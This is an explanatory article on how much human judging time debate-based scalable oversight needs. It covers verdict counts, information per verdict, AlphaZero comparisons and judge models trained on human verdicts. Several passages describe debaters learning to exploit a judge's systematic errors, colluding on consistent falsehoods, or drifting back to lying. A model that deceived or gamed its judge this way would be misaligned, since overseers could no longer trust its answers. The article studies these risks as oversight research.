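# Human feedback bandwidth in debate and other scalable oversight protocols

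## How debate training works and where human judgments enter it

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check by themselves. Two AI systems argue in front of a judge, the judge picks a winner, and both systems learn from that verdict as their reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. It is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for their supervisors to evaluate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the field's central challenge as getting a reliable reward when human supervision is scarce or less capable than the system under supervision. These are separate problems, and Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly for judges who lack ability. Researchers disagree about whether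 it also works with judges who lack time.

### Work that people cannot check

People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper, and a system can learn these by imitation. For other tasks, people can recognise success but cannot perform the task themselves. Few people could steer a simulated robot's joints through a backflip, but anyone can see whether the robot landed one. In still harder tasks, a person cannot tell good work from bad even while looking at it. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post that accompanied the paper, gives the examples of an agent working in computer security and an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots. If people reward such an agent according to their impressions, they will reward work that looks right even when it is wrong.

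A second AI system can help by pointing out flaws in the first one's work, but its criticism may also be flawed, and the person may be no better at checking the criticism than the original answer. Debate therefore lets each system attack what the other has just said, until the remaining dispute is small enough for a person to settle.

### The rules of the game

In its simplest form the game has five rules.

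1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its probability of winning.

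The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, for example to give the win to the debater who said the most useful true thing. Unlike a school debating contest, the game assigns no sides, so no debater has to defend a falsehood. A debater also doesn't have to rebut everything the opponent said, because exposing a flaw in one argument is enough. The debaters need to argue only during training. Afterward, the system can give its answer, as in the second rule, without running the rest of the debate.

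Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater that opens with a falsehood should expect to lose to an equally capable opponent, so training debaters to win also trains them to be honest. The rules don't guarantee that the claim holds, and Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical claim that may be true in some settings and false in others.

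### One line of argument for a whole tree

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, which is hard to evaluate on its own because a better destination may exist. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with him. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look right. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back to Bali.

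The debate ends when one debater resigns because it has nothing more to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge's own certainty is a poor signal for stopping. The judge may have felt sure of Bali after Bob's opening, having forgotten about passports, and just as sure of Alaska after Alice's objection, having never heard of expedited passport service.

The debaters left out nearly everything relevant to the choice, including Bali's beaches and the Alaskan summer. The full case for a destination is a tree, in which every point has many counterpoints and each of those has many more. The tree is far too large to show to a person, and the debate follows one path through it. A debater should not gain by changing the subject. If Alice had answered "Bali" by switching to Hawaii, she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska, and Bob should win.

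One path is evidence about the rest because each debater picks the strongest reply available at every turn. If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. When her best objection fails, the judge has reason to think that the objections she passed over would have failed too.

Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on an immense tree of possible continuations, so a novice cannot judge an opening move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play against the first until the game ends, and the novice can then count the score. Because both players are strong, the result is evidence about the opening move, even if the novice understood none of the moves in between.

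The inference depends on how well both sides play. A game between two beginners is weak evidence about an opening, and if Bob does not know about expedited passports, the judge settles on Alaska for a bad reason. Debate therefore requires training that produces strong debaters. When the judge is human, a person has to supply the score for that training, whereas in Go a program can compute the final score from the rules instantly and without error, as often as training requires.

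### Self-play and the verdicts it consumes

Debaters improve through self-play, competing against copies of themselves, as AlphaZero did to learn Go. An untrained Alice needs only to beat an untrained Bob, and as either improves, the other faces a harder opponent. Self-play also keeps the two sides evenly matched, because the same network can play both parts. This matters for honesty because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob could not refute.

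Success in Go does not prove that self-play will work for argument. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then start losing to a debater that has gone back to lying. Training debaters against opponents from earlier stages of training can sometimes prevent such cycles, but it is not guaranteed to.

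Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used this procedure in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one language model to play both debaters on mathematics problems. As Alice, it wrote a solution, and as Bob, it wrote a critique. A weaker language model acted as judge and voted eight times on each debate. Alice's reward was r, the share of votes she received, and Bob's was 1 − r, apart from penalties for excess length and bad formatting.

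The training program picked one turn of the debate at random and kept everything before it fixed. It then generated several alternative versions of that turn, continued the debate from each one to a verdict, and used the resulting rewards to adjust the model. Each question therefore required several verdicts, and a training run includes many questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton call it "hopelessly impractical" to get fast human judgments when a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

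### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

This problem arose in reinforcement learning before debate was proposed. A reinforcement learning system tries things out and receives rewards, and it may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so it is impractical for a person to give every reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead trained a second network, now usually called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. The system trained on the reward model's predictions while people kept making new comparisons. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

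This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps for language models: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on problems whose answers a program can verify.

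RLHF saves human time but still requires people who can tell which of two outputs is better. In debate, a person judges an argument about the output rather than the output itself, and the rest of the training process can stay the same. Irving and colleagues already expected human time to run short, and suggested that a model trained to predict human verdicts could judge most debates.

### Four quantities

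Human feedback bandwidth is the amount of useful information about the intended goal that human judges provide per hour of their time. Discussions of whether debate can work with the available bandwidth tend to conflate four quantities.

The number of human checks per question is the number of items a judge has to inspect to decide one debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits the judge reads. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) counts how many times the protocol calls for a human rater's opinion. Either number can be small because the debaters find the point in dispute.

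The time a judge needs for each verdict depends on how hard the check is. Christiano and colleagues' raters needed three to five seconds to compare two clips, so the 700 comparisons behind one set of their robotics results amount to less than an hour. A debate verdict can take far longer. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow down to one inference about "forgetful functors", a term the judge has never seen. Checking even that one inference may be slow. At ten minutes each, 700 verdicts would take about 117 hours.

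When the judge only names a winner, a verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it carries the full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If one debater wins with probability p, the average verdict carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 0.47 bits when p = 0.9. Judging errors also reduce the information. In evenly matched debates, a judge who names the wrong winner one time in ten, at random, conveys about 0.53 bits about who deserved to win, and a judge who errs three times in ten conveys 0.12.

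The verdict also covers the whole debate and does not identify which statement decided it, much as an amateur can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes. A judge could convey more by giving scores on a scale. Irving and colleagues consider this option but say it is unclear how to ask people for such scores.

Evaluations per training run are the verdicts that the learning algorithm uses from start to finish. Their number depends mostly on the algorithm and on how much the debaters have to learn, and hardly at all on how well the protocol reduces the judge's work. Tree search, which explores many continuations before choosing a move, can require especially many evaluations. In a demonstration with images of handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues used 10,000 per move, with a small image classifier in place of the human judge.

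A small example shows how far the first quantity can differ from the last. Take a calculation with 1,024 steps. In a protocol known as cross-examination, Alice writes down the result of every step, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' count, the judge reads 13 bits: ten that identify the step, one for Alice's result for that step, and two for its inputs. Suppose this takes a person one minute.

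To illustrate with invented figures, suppose training takes 1,000 updates and each update uses 500 debates. The run needs 500,000 verdicts. At one minute each, that is about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person. The debaters receive at most 500,000 bits from these verdicts. A better protocol might halve the time per verdict, but the run would still need 500,000 of them. If people judged only 100 debates and a machine judged the rest, the human work would take 100 hours even with an hour of careful reading per question.

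There are four views on how serious the gap is. The first is that human judgment is too slow, because learning to debate well takes more verdicts than people can deliver. The second is that a trained judge model can fill the gap, while people design the rules, audit the results and revise the protocol, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton envisage. The third, encouraged by theoretical work on debate, is that a good protocol needs so few human checks per question that human time is no longer the obstacle. The fourth, which opposes the other three, is that the accuracy of judgments matters more than their number, since systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes this risk in its survey of earlier work.

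## The view that human judgment is too slow to train debaters

The strongest board game programs needed millions of training games, each scored automatically and instantly. A person judging a debate about a security audit has to read and think about the arguments. On this view, developers would run out of human time long before the debaters were good enough to be worth judging.

Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits makes the problem concrete, because they published the settings of the tree search that played the debates.

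### How tree search uses evaluations

Tree search treats a game as a tree of positions joined by moves. The full tree is usually too large to examine, so Monte Carlo tree search, which the digit experiment used, repeats four steps to sample the tree, concentrating on the promising parts.

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows moves through the part of the tree it has already explored. It favours moves that have done well so far and moves that it has rarely tried.
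2. Expansion: when it reaches the edge of the explored tree, it adds a new position.
3. Evaluation: a judge, a neural network or the rules of the game give that position a value.
4. Backing up: the program adds the value to the running average of every move on the path it took, and adds one to each move's visit count.

One pass through these steps is called a rollout or simulation. After a fixed number of rollouts, the program plays the move it has visited most often, then searches again from the new position.

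In the digit experiment, a move reveals one pixel of an image. For revealing pixel a in position s, Irving and colleagues give this selection rule:

U(s, a) = c × P × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried pixel a from position s, and the sum is the total number of tries across all available pixels. They set c to 1 and P to 1 divided by the number of nonzero pixels in the image. The printed formula includes only the term that favors rarely tried moves. The method they cite, from the Go program AlphaGo Zero, adds each move's average value so far and picks the move with the highest total.

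For an image with 100 nonzero pixels, the bonus after 10,000 rollouts is 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of times the search has tried a pixel. A pixel tried 9 times gets 0.1, and one tried 99 times gets 0.01. The search will return to the less-tried pixel unless its average value is more than 0.09 worse. This keeps the search from missing a good move that looked bad at first, but it also makes the search evaluate moves that turn out to be useless.

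### The judge's workload in the digit experiment

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image. One claimed the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had four or six. They could not lie about a pixel, but the dishonest debater could choose misleading ones. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the revealed pixels and scored each of the ten digits. The debater whose digit scored higher won.

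Irving and colleagues trained the judge in advance on randomly chosen pixels and then left it unchanged. Debate made it much more accurate.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater wins, moving first | Honest debater wins, moving second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 83.8% | 86.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 87.4% | 90.4% | 88.9% |

The honest debater got credit for an image only if it beat all nine possible lies. It is reasonable to compare this result with the judge's unaided accuracy, because a classifier picks the right digit only when that digit outscores the other nine. The liar had to commit to its digit before the first pixel was revealed. When it could change its claim during the game, the honest debater's average fell to 74.4 percent with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four.

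The search used 10,000 rollouts per move, and each rollout ended with an evaluation by the judge, so a six-pixel game took up to 60,000 evaluations. Irving and colleagues played a game for each of the nine lies and repeated each game with three random seeds to reduce noise. With one debater always moving first, one image took up to 1.62 million evaluations (10,000 × 6 × 9 × 3). Experimenters have set a ten-minute limit for people judging written debates. At ten minutes each, the evaluations for one image would take a person up to 270,000 hours, or about 135 years of full-time work.

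The total overstates what training would need. The nine lies and three seeds served to measure how often honesty wins, and a developer who only wanted to play one strong debate could skip them. That leaves 60,000 evaluations, or 10,000 hours at ten minutes each. Many of those evaluations are repeats. With 100 nonzero pixels, only 95 final pictures are possible once five pixels are showing, so nearly all of the last 10,000 rollouts end at a picture the judge has already scored. Reusing earlier scores would reduce the game to about 45,000 evaluations. Looking at six pixels also takes much less than ten minutes. At four seconds each, all 60,000 evaluations would take 67 hours.

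Ten minutes is a reasonable time to allow for a debate in words, but the search then has far more moves to consider. If a statement has 20 words and each can be any of 1,000 common words, there are 10⁶⁰ possible statements. Most are nonsense that a language model would never propose, but a disputed question still leaves many sensible replies at every turn. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* that existing algorithms for repeated games need more computation per round as the number of available actions grows, which can be prohibitive when the actions are pieces of language. They study algorithms that instead call on an oracle, an idealised subroutine that stands for access to an AI system. This addresses the computational problem, but in a real debate the AI system would still have to learn which arguments persuade the judge.

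The digit debaters also started their search afresh on every image, so they learned nothing from earlier images and the next one would take as much work as the last. Training a neural network spreads that work over many questions. AlphaZero is the best-known example of combining search with a trained network.

### AlphaZero's games and simulations

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each of three games. Each copy started from random play and ran 800 simulations per move.

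| Game | Training games | Training time | Human time at ten minutes per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 7.3 million hours |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 4 million hours |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 3.5 million hours |

If a game of Go lasts 200 moves, it involves 160,000 simulations, and 21 million such games would involve more than 3 trillion. AlphaZero did not need a verdict from the rules for most of these simulations, because its neural network evaluated the positions. For any position, the network produces a probability for each move and a value v, its estimate of the final result, and the search uses v in the evaluation step.

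At the end of a game, the rules supply the actual result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

The first part is the error in the predicted result. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities p approach π, the probabilities the search assigned to the moves based on how often it visited them. The last part discourages large values of the network's parameters θ. Training therefore uses one final result to correct the value estimates for positions throughout the game, and uses the search's probabilities to correct the network's probabilities at each move.

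So the fair comparison for debate is with AlphaZero's games. (The rules also score any simulation that reaches the end of a game, so they were applied somewhat more than once per game.) AlphaZero finished about 170 games of Go per second. Even by this count, matching it would take about 100,000 human judges working at once, each giving six verdicts an hour. AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol, less than a quarter of the way through training. If the games were spread evenly over training, that took about 5 million games, which would be more than 800,000 hours of human judging.

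*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* attributes AlphaZero's success to how easy it is to check who has won a finished game of Go. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) is more hopeful, and treats self-play in games as some evidence that debate could compete with other ways of solving problems on a wider range of tasks. Both can be right. The games are good evidence that self-play produces strong players when results take almost no effort to obtain, but they don't show how strong the players would be after a few thousand results.

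Debaters probably need fewer verdicts than AlphaZero's figures imply, because AlphaZero began with random moves, whereas a modern debater begins as a language model that can already write an argument. But learning to debate can still be slow. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment on mathematics problems, debate took longer to reach its best accuracy than training a single solver with the same machine judge. They had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and half of each batch trained the model to criticise solutions rather than solve problems. The machine judge voted eight times on each debate. If people cast those votes instead, at ten minutes each, one debate would take 80 minutes of their time.

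### How much information a verdict carries

Suppose each debater is equally likely to deserve the win, so a perfect judge's verdict would carry one bit. If the judge instead names the right debater with probability p and errs at random, an observer who hears the verdict assigns probability p to the named debater deserving the win. The remaining uncertainty is the binary entropy h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), so the verdict supplies 1 − h(p) bits. At 80 percent accuracy, h is 0.72 and the verdict supplies 0.28 bits.

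| Judge's accuracy | Bits per verdict | Bits per hour at six verdicts an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 6.0 |

A more accurate judge can take much longer over each verdict and still supply as much information per hour. A judge who is right 90 percent of the time can take almost twice as long as one who is right 80 percent of the time, and more than four times as long as one who is right 70 percent of the time.

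Even at these low rates, human feedback can be enough if the learner already knows most of what it needs. Twenty bits can pick one option out of about a million. With a judge who is 80 percent accurate, that would take at least 72 verdicts, or 12 hours, if each verdict ruled out as many of the remaining options as possible. Reinforcement learning is far less efficient because it makes small adjustments in response to noisy rewards, so the formula gives only a minimum for human time, and the real requirement could be much greater. The argument that human judgment is too slow therefore depends on the inefficiency of present training methods as well as the low bit rate.

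The formula also counts every verdict as new information, although a second verdict on a nearly identical debate may add nothing new. It gives a verdict on a dangerous plan no more weight than one on a trivial dispute, and it leaves out any reasons the judge might write down.

Its most serious omission is systematic error. If three judges are each right 90 percent of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 97 percent of the time. If all three fall for the same trick, voting doesn't help, and training will teach the debaters to use the trick. The formula doesn't account for this, and at p = 0 it assigns a full bit to a judge who is always wrong. An observer who knew about the errors could reverse each verdict, but a debater trained on the verdicts as rewards would learn to give wrong answers.

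The digit experiment shows how search finds such weaknesses. The judge's mistakes were spread fairly widely across the digits when it saw random pixels, but the successful lies in debates were concentrated on 8 and 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the game did not allow that move, and faster judging would not have helped.

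### Finding the statement that decided the debate

Even after a correct verdict, training still has to solve the problem of credit assignment, or working out which statements deserved the reward. Suppose Alice makes five statements and wins because of the second, although the fourth was a blunder that Bob failed to notice. A training algorithm that rewards all five will encourage the blunder too, until enough other debates have shown that it usually loses.

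Kenton and colleagues' method of trying several versions of one turn can isolate a statement's effect, but detecting a small improvement takes many verdicts. Suppose one version wins 55 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. With n verdicts on each version, the measured difference in win rates has a standard error of about √(1/(2n)). Reducing that to 2.5 percentage points, half the true difference, takes 800 verdicts per version. Comparing the two versions therefore takes 1,600 verdicts, or about 267 hours at 10 minutes each.

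Training does not have to settle every such comparison. Errors partly cancel when an algorithm averages over many debates, and a statement that exposes an obvious lie may raise the win rate by much more than five points. But averaging over many debates requires more verdicts than human judges can supply.

AlphaZero avoids much of this difficulty because its value network and search give it feedback on individual moves. Debaters could get similar feedback from a model that predicts the verdict partway through a debate, but people would then supervise that model instead of judging every debate.

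Another option is to ask the judge about each statement. Irving and colleagues describe a version of debate in which a new pair of debaters takes over at every step and the judge decides who won each pair. A debater in the seventh pair has no reason to defend a lie told by the second. But the judge has to assess statements in the middle of an argument, which may be much harder than deciding who won overall.

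Binary verdicts can also encourage gambling. A Go player who is behind may start a reckless fight, because losing by fifty points is no worse than losing by one. A losing debater might likewise try a misleading argument that usually fails but sometimes wins. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could give Alice a score a between −1 and 1, and Bob −a, so that a debater no longer benefits from a gamble that lowers its average score. The judge then has to give more information in each verdict, which may take more time.

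### Judging debaters who are not yet any good

The theory of debate mostly describes what happens once both debaters play well. Early in training they don't, and judges' verdicts may do little to improve them.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked for the sum of 3, 9, 4, 7, 6, 2, 8 and 5, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. Alice answers 44, claiming that the first four numbers add up to 23 and the last four to 21. Bob disputes the 21. Alice splits it into 8 and 13, Bob disputes the 13, and the judge adds 8 and 5 and finds that Alice is right. If both debaters are skilled, this is good evidence for 44, because Bob would have disputed the 23 if it had been false.

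When both debaters are beginners, a claim that survives Bob's attack is weak evidence for Alice's answer, because Bob may have attacked at random and missed a real error in the first half. A judge who votes for whichever answer seems more likely has confirmed only a few small sums and has little reason to believe the whole answer. Alice may even do worse by breaking her answer into parts, since every additional claim gives Bob something to attack. The debaters need to learn to break problems down, but the verdicts barely reward it. Late in training, if Alice is nearly always right, the judge may start to trust her and discount Bob's objections, which gives Bob less reason to look for errors.

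Judges could follow a stricter rule and accept any claim that the opponent had time to challenge but didn't. This rewards Alice for breaking the problem down from the beginning. But the rule assumes that opponents challenge false claims when they have time, which is often untrue early in training, so some verdicts will reward wrong answers. Developers with unlimited verdicts could wait for the debaters to improve despite these errors, but if they have only a few thousand, an uninformative early period could use up most of them.

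In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this learning problem mathematically. They point out that debaters may be unable to find a winning strategy even when one exists. In their model, each round brings a new question with two possible answers. The first debater proposes an answer, both debaters give arguments, and the judge gives one verdict. The debaters never see the correct answer. They know a set of rules that includes the judge's decision rule, but they don't know which one the judge uses. The model counts the wrong answers the first debater proposes.

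Lechner and colleagues find cases in which opposing debaters can never learn, but debaters that cooperate to discover the judge's rule learn after a fixed number of mistakes. The second debater cooperates by offering counterarguments that help reach the right conclusion, even if they don't help it win. If real debates resemble these cases, playing to win is a poor use of scarce verdicts. The cases are mathematical constructions, though, and cooperation also carries a risk. Irving and colleagues warn that if both debaters gain from appearing honest, they can collude on false statements that sound consistent.

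The same model suggests that when verdicts are few, they need to be accurate. For any constant d greater than 1, Lechner and colleagues construct problems that debaters can learn with d mistakes when every verdict is correct. If k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d × k. In the ordinary version of this kind of learning, where the learner sees an answer after each guess, the learner's error rate can eventually fall to the rate of errors in those answers, but in debate it may never fall that far.

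*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists what debate would need to reward the right behaviour. The requirements include good human input and a guarantee about exploration, meaning some assurance that training will find the strong arguments the theory relies on. More human hours would help with exploration only to the extent that the verdicts steer training toward those arguments.

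### Competing with training that needs no people

If debate works with human judges but is slow, developers might still choose something faster. Irving and colleagues concede that debate could lose to self-play in simulated environments that have little to do with human goals. A simulator can generate experience much faster than people can answer questions, and a system may acquire complex abilities in the simulator even if the training does nothing to make it safe.

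Training on mathematics and programming problems that a program can check has a similar speed advantage, because it can run around the clock without human judges. Debate is most useful for work that no program can check, such as open-ended research, but skills learned on checkable problems may carry over to that work. A developer who sees rapid progress from automatic checks may not want to wait for human verdicts.

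Irving and colleagues offer some reasons why debate could keep up. Looking for objections to one's own position is a good way to think, so practice in debate may improve a system's answers. They also argue that people may be better off waiting for a system that can explain its answers than using a stronger one that can't, provided the delay is acceptable. That depends partly on what competitors do in the meantime. Irving and colleagues add that even if models of human judges shorten the delay, debate may find it hard to compete with training in purely simulated environments.

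## The view that a trained judge model can supply the missing judgments

Irving and colleagues suggested having people judge only a sample of the debates and training a model on their verdicts to judge most of the rest. Developers can test how well the model substitutes for a person by showing both the same debate and comparing their verdicts.

Irving and colleagues assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. They conclude that the judge model can be less capable than the debaters and can therefore learn from less data. If they are right, the amount of human work depends mainly on how hard debates are to judge, and debaters could play millions of practice debates while people judged only a few thousand.

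### How a model learns to predict human judgments

Christiano and colleagues used this method for simulated robots and video games. They trained a reward model, or reward predictor, on people's comparisons of short clips, with labelling and training happening at the same time. People could also call two clips equal or say that they couldn't compare them.

People never tell the predictor how much reward a clip deserves, because Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them. The predictor therefore needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which resembles the Elo rating system in chess:

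P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards, added up over each clip. If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is 73 percent. Only the difference between the two totals matters. Training then adjusts the predictor to reduce the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(clip 1) + μ₂ log P(clip 2)]

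Here μ₁ is 1 if the person chose clip 1 and 0 if the person chose clip 2, μ₂ is the reverse, and both are ½ for a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.31 for choosing clip 1 and 1.31 for choosing clip 2, so a surprising choice changes the predictor more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the 73 percent to 71 percent and limits the effect of a careless answer.

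A judge model for debate could work in the same way, since a verdict is a comparison between two debaters. The model would read the transcript, give each debater a score and turn the difference into a probability p that a person would choose Alice. Alice would receive p and Bob 1 − p, which keeps the game zero-sum. Unlike a human verdict, these rewards would also show a losing debater how close it came to winning.

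People have to keep judging throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the predictor learned only part of the goal, because the agent later reached situations that the comparisons didn't cover. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. Debaters will also make arguments that didn't appear in the early debates.

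### How many labels training takes

In 2017, simulated robots trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, about five hours of work, and the results were more mixed. On Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost $36 in wages, compared with $25 for computing, and saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels further. If each debate verdict took ten minutes, 5,500 verdicts would take 917 hours and cost about $6,600 at the same wage, which a company that trains large language models could easily afford.

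Language models must handle a much wider range of requests than an Atari agent. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on varied prompts, including writing, coding and mathematics. Their method updates the reward model and the language model as comparisons arrive, and selects the comparisons expected to be most informative. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched what the usual approach, which collects every comparison before updating the model, achieved with more than 200,000. They project that their method could match with a million labels what the usual approach would achieve with a billion, but that figure comes from extending fitted curves well beyond their data.

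The comparisons came not from people but from a simulator, a reward model that was based on a larger system, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and that Google had trained on real human feedback. The count of 20,000 labels therefore excludes any human work that went into the simulator, and real people may be less consistent than it was. Asghari and colleagues mention debate as a possible extension of their method. If each debate verdict took ten minutes, 20,000 would take about 3,300 hours, roughly a month's work for 20 people.

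Developers say less about their commercial systems. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes replacing conventional reward models with a language model that judges by rubrics, or written lists of criteria. The report says this improved performance with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", which is the company's own assessment rather than a count. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds similar criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, and notes that developers often only partly document these practices. The public evidence supports figures in the tens of thousands for research experiments but provides no reliable figure for the leading commercial models.

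### From 400 verdicts to 4 million rewards

Suppose people judge 400 debates at ten minutes each, which takes 67 hours, and a judge model learns from their verdicts. The model then supplies the rewards for the training run of 500,000 debates in the earlier example, but the algorithm now tries eight versions of one turn in each debate. The run needs 4 million rewards, or 10,000 for every human verdict. People would need about 667,000 hours to supply all 4 million.

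The judge model has multiplied the number of evaluations by 10,000, but it hasn't added any information about what people want. Let W be what people want, V the 400 verdicts, R the 4 million rewards, and M everything the model knew before it saw a verdict. The verdicts are the only new source of information about W, so the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

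I(W; R | M) ≤ I(W; V | M) ≤ 400 bits

I(W; R | M) is the information the rewards provide about W beyond what M provides. If people name the wrong winner one time in ten, at random, the limit falls to about 212 bits.

The judge model can still be more accurate than the people it learned from. If many debates depend on the same point, a model that learns the majority view removes most of the random error, as a vote among several judges does, but systematic errors remain. Irving and colleagues allow for this improvement when they write that supervised learning can't go beyond its training data except by removing unsystematic errors.

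Rare disputes are another weak point. If a certain kind of dispute comes up in one debate in a thousand, a random sample of 400 debates has a 67 percent chance of containing no example of it. The training run would still include about 4,000 rewards for such disputes, and the judge model would produce all of them by generalizing from other debates or from its earlier training.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, multiplied judgments in this way to train models that write stories. They began with 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit and treated the story with more votes as the better one. A judge model with 32 billion parameters, trained on these pairs, agreed with the votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs. It then labelled about 21,800 pairs, which were used to train smaller judges. In a typical run, a small judge compared about 88,000 pairs of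 newly written stories. Nobody supplied new preferences after the Reddit votes, and the small judges learned about those votes only through the larger judge's imperfect labels.

### Whether a weaker judge needs less data

The argument for a weaker judge is that checking a good argument can be easier than finding one. In the debate about the sum of eight numbers, Alice had to know the total and Bob had to decide which part to attack, while the judge only had to add 8 and 5. But a debate can also end in a step that is hard to check, like the inference about forgetful functors. A judge model must also predict what a person would decide, which may depend on the person's existing beliefs as well as on the argument, so a model could be good at logic and still predict verdicts badly.

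*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested weaker judges on programming and logic problems. A strong language model proposed a solution, a critic using the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In one pairing, the stronger model could solve 62.5 percent of the logic puzzles by itself and the judge only 12.5 percent. Even so, the judge scored 14 percentage points higher with a critic than in consultancy, where one AI argues for its answer unopposed. (The score, called macro-F1, gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.)

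Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge became much less likely to check the solution after a critic had spoken. So a judge can be much weaker than the debaters, but only if it can check what they say and does so. These judges received no training, so the experiment doesn't show how many verdicts a weaker judge would need to learn from.

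Learning theory offers some support for the idea that an easier task needs less data. Suppose human verdicts follow one of N possible rules, and a model picks a rule that agrees with every verdict it has seen. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new debates of the same kind, provided that the number of verdicts m satisfies

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

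When ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a rule that takes 100 bits to specify (N = 2¹⁰⁰) needs at most 723 verdicts, and one that takes 1,000 bits needs at most about 7,000. A simpler rule for judging therefore needs fewer verdicts, at least when the verdicts contain no errors.

A weaker model may still have more to learn. Suppose people always rule against a debater who invents a citation. A small model may have to learn from the verdicts what an invented citation is, whereas a large language model already knows and only has to learn that people punish it. The formula doesn't capture the large model's advantage because it treats all N rules alike. Models with billions of adjustable parameters learn preferences from thousands of examples, although the formula alone would seem to require billions of verdicts.

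*RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) provided early evidence for this view. It found that agents pick up information about the preferences of people in their environment, and that a preference predictor needs less training data when it uses this information.

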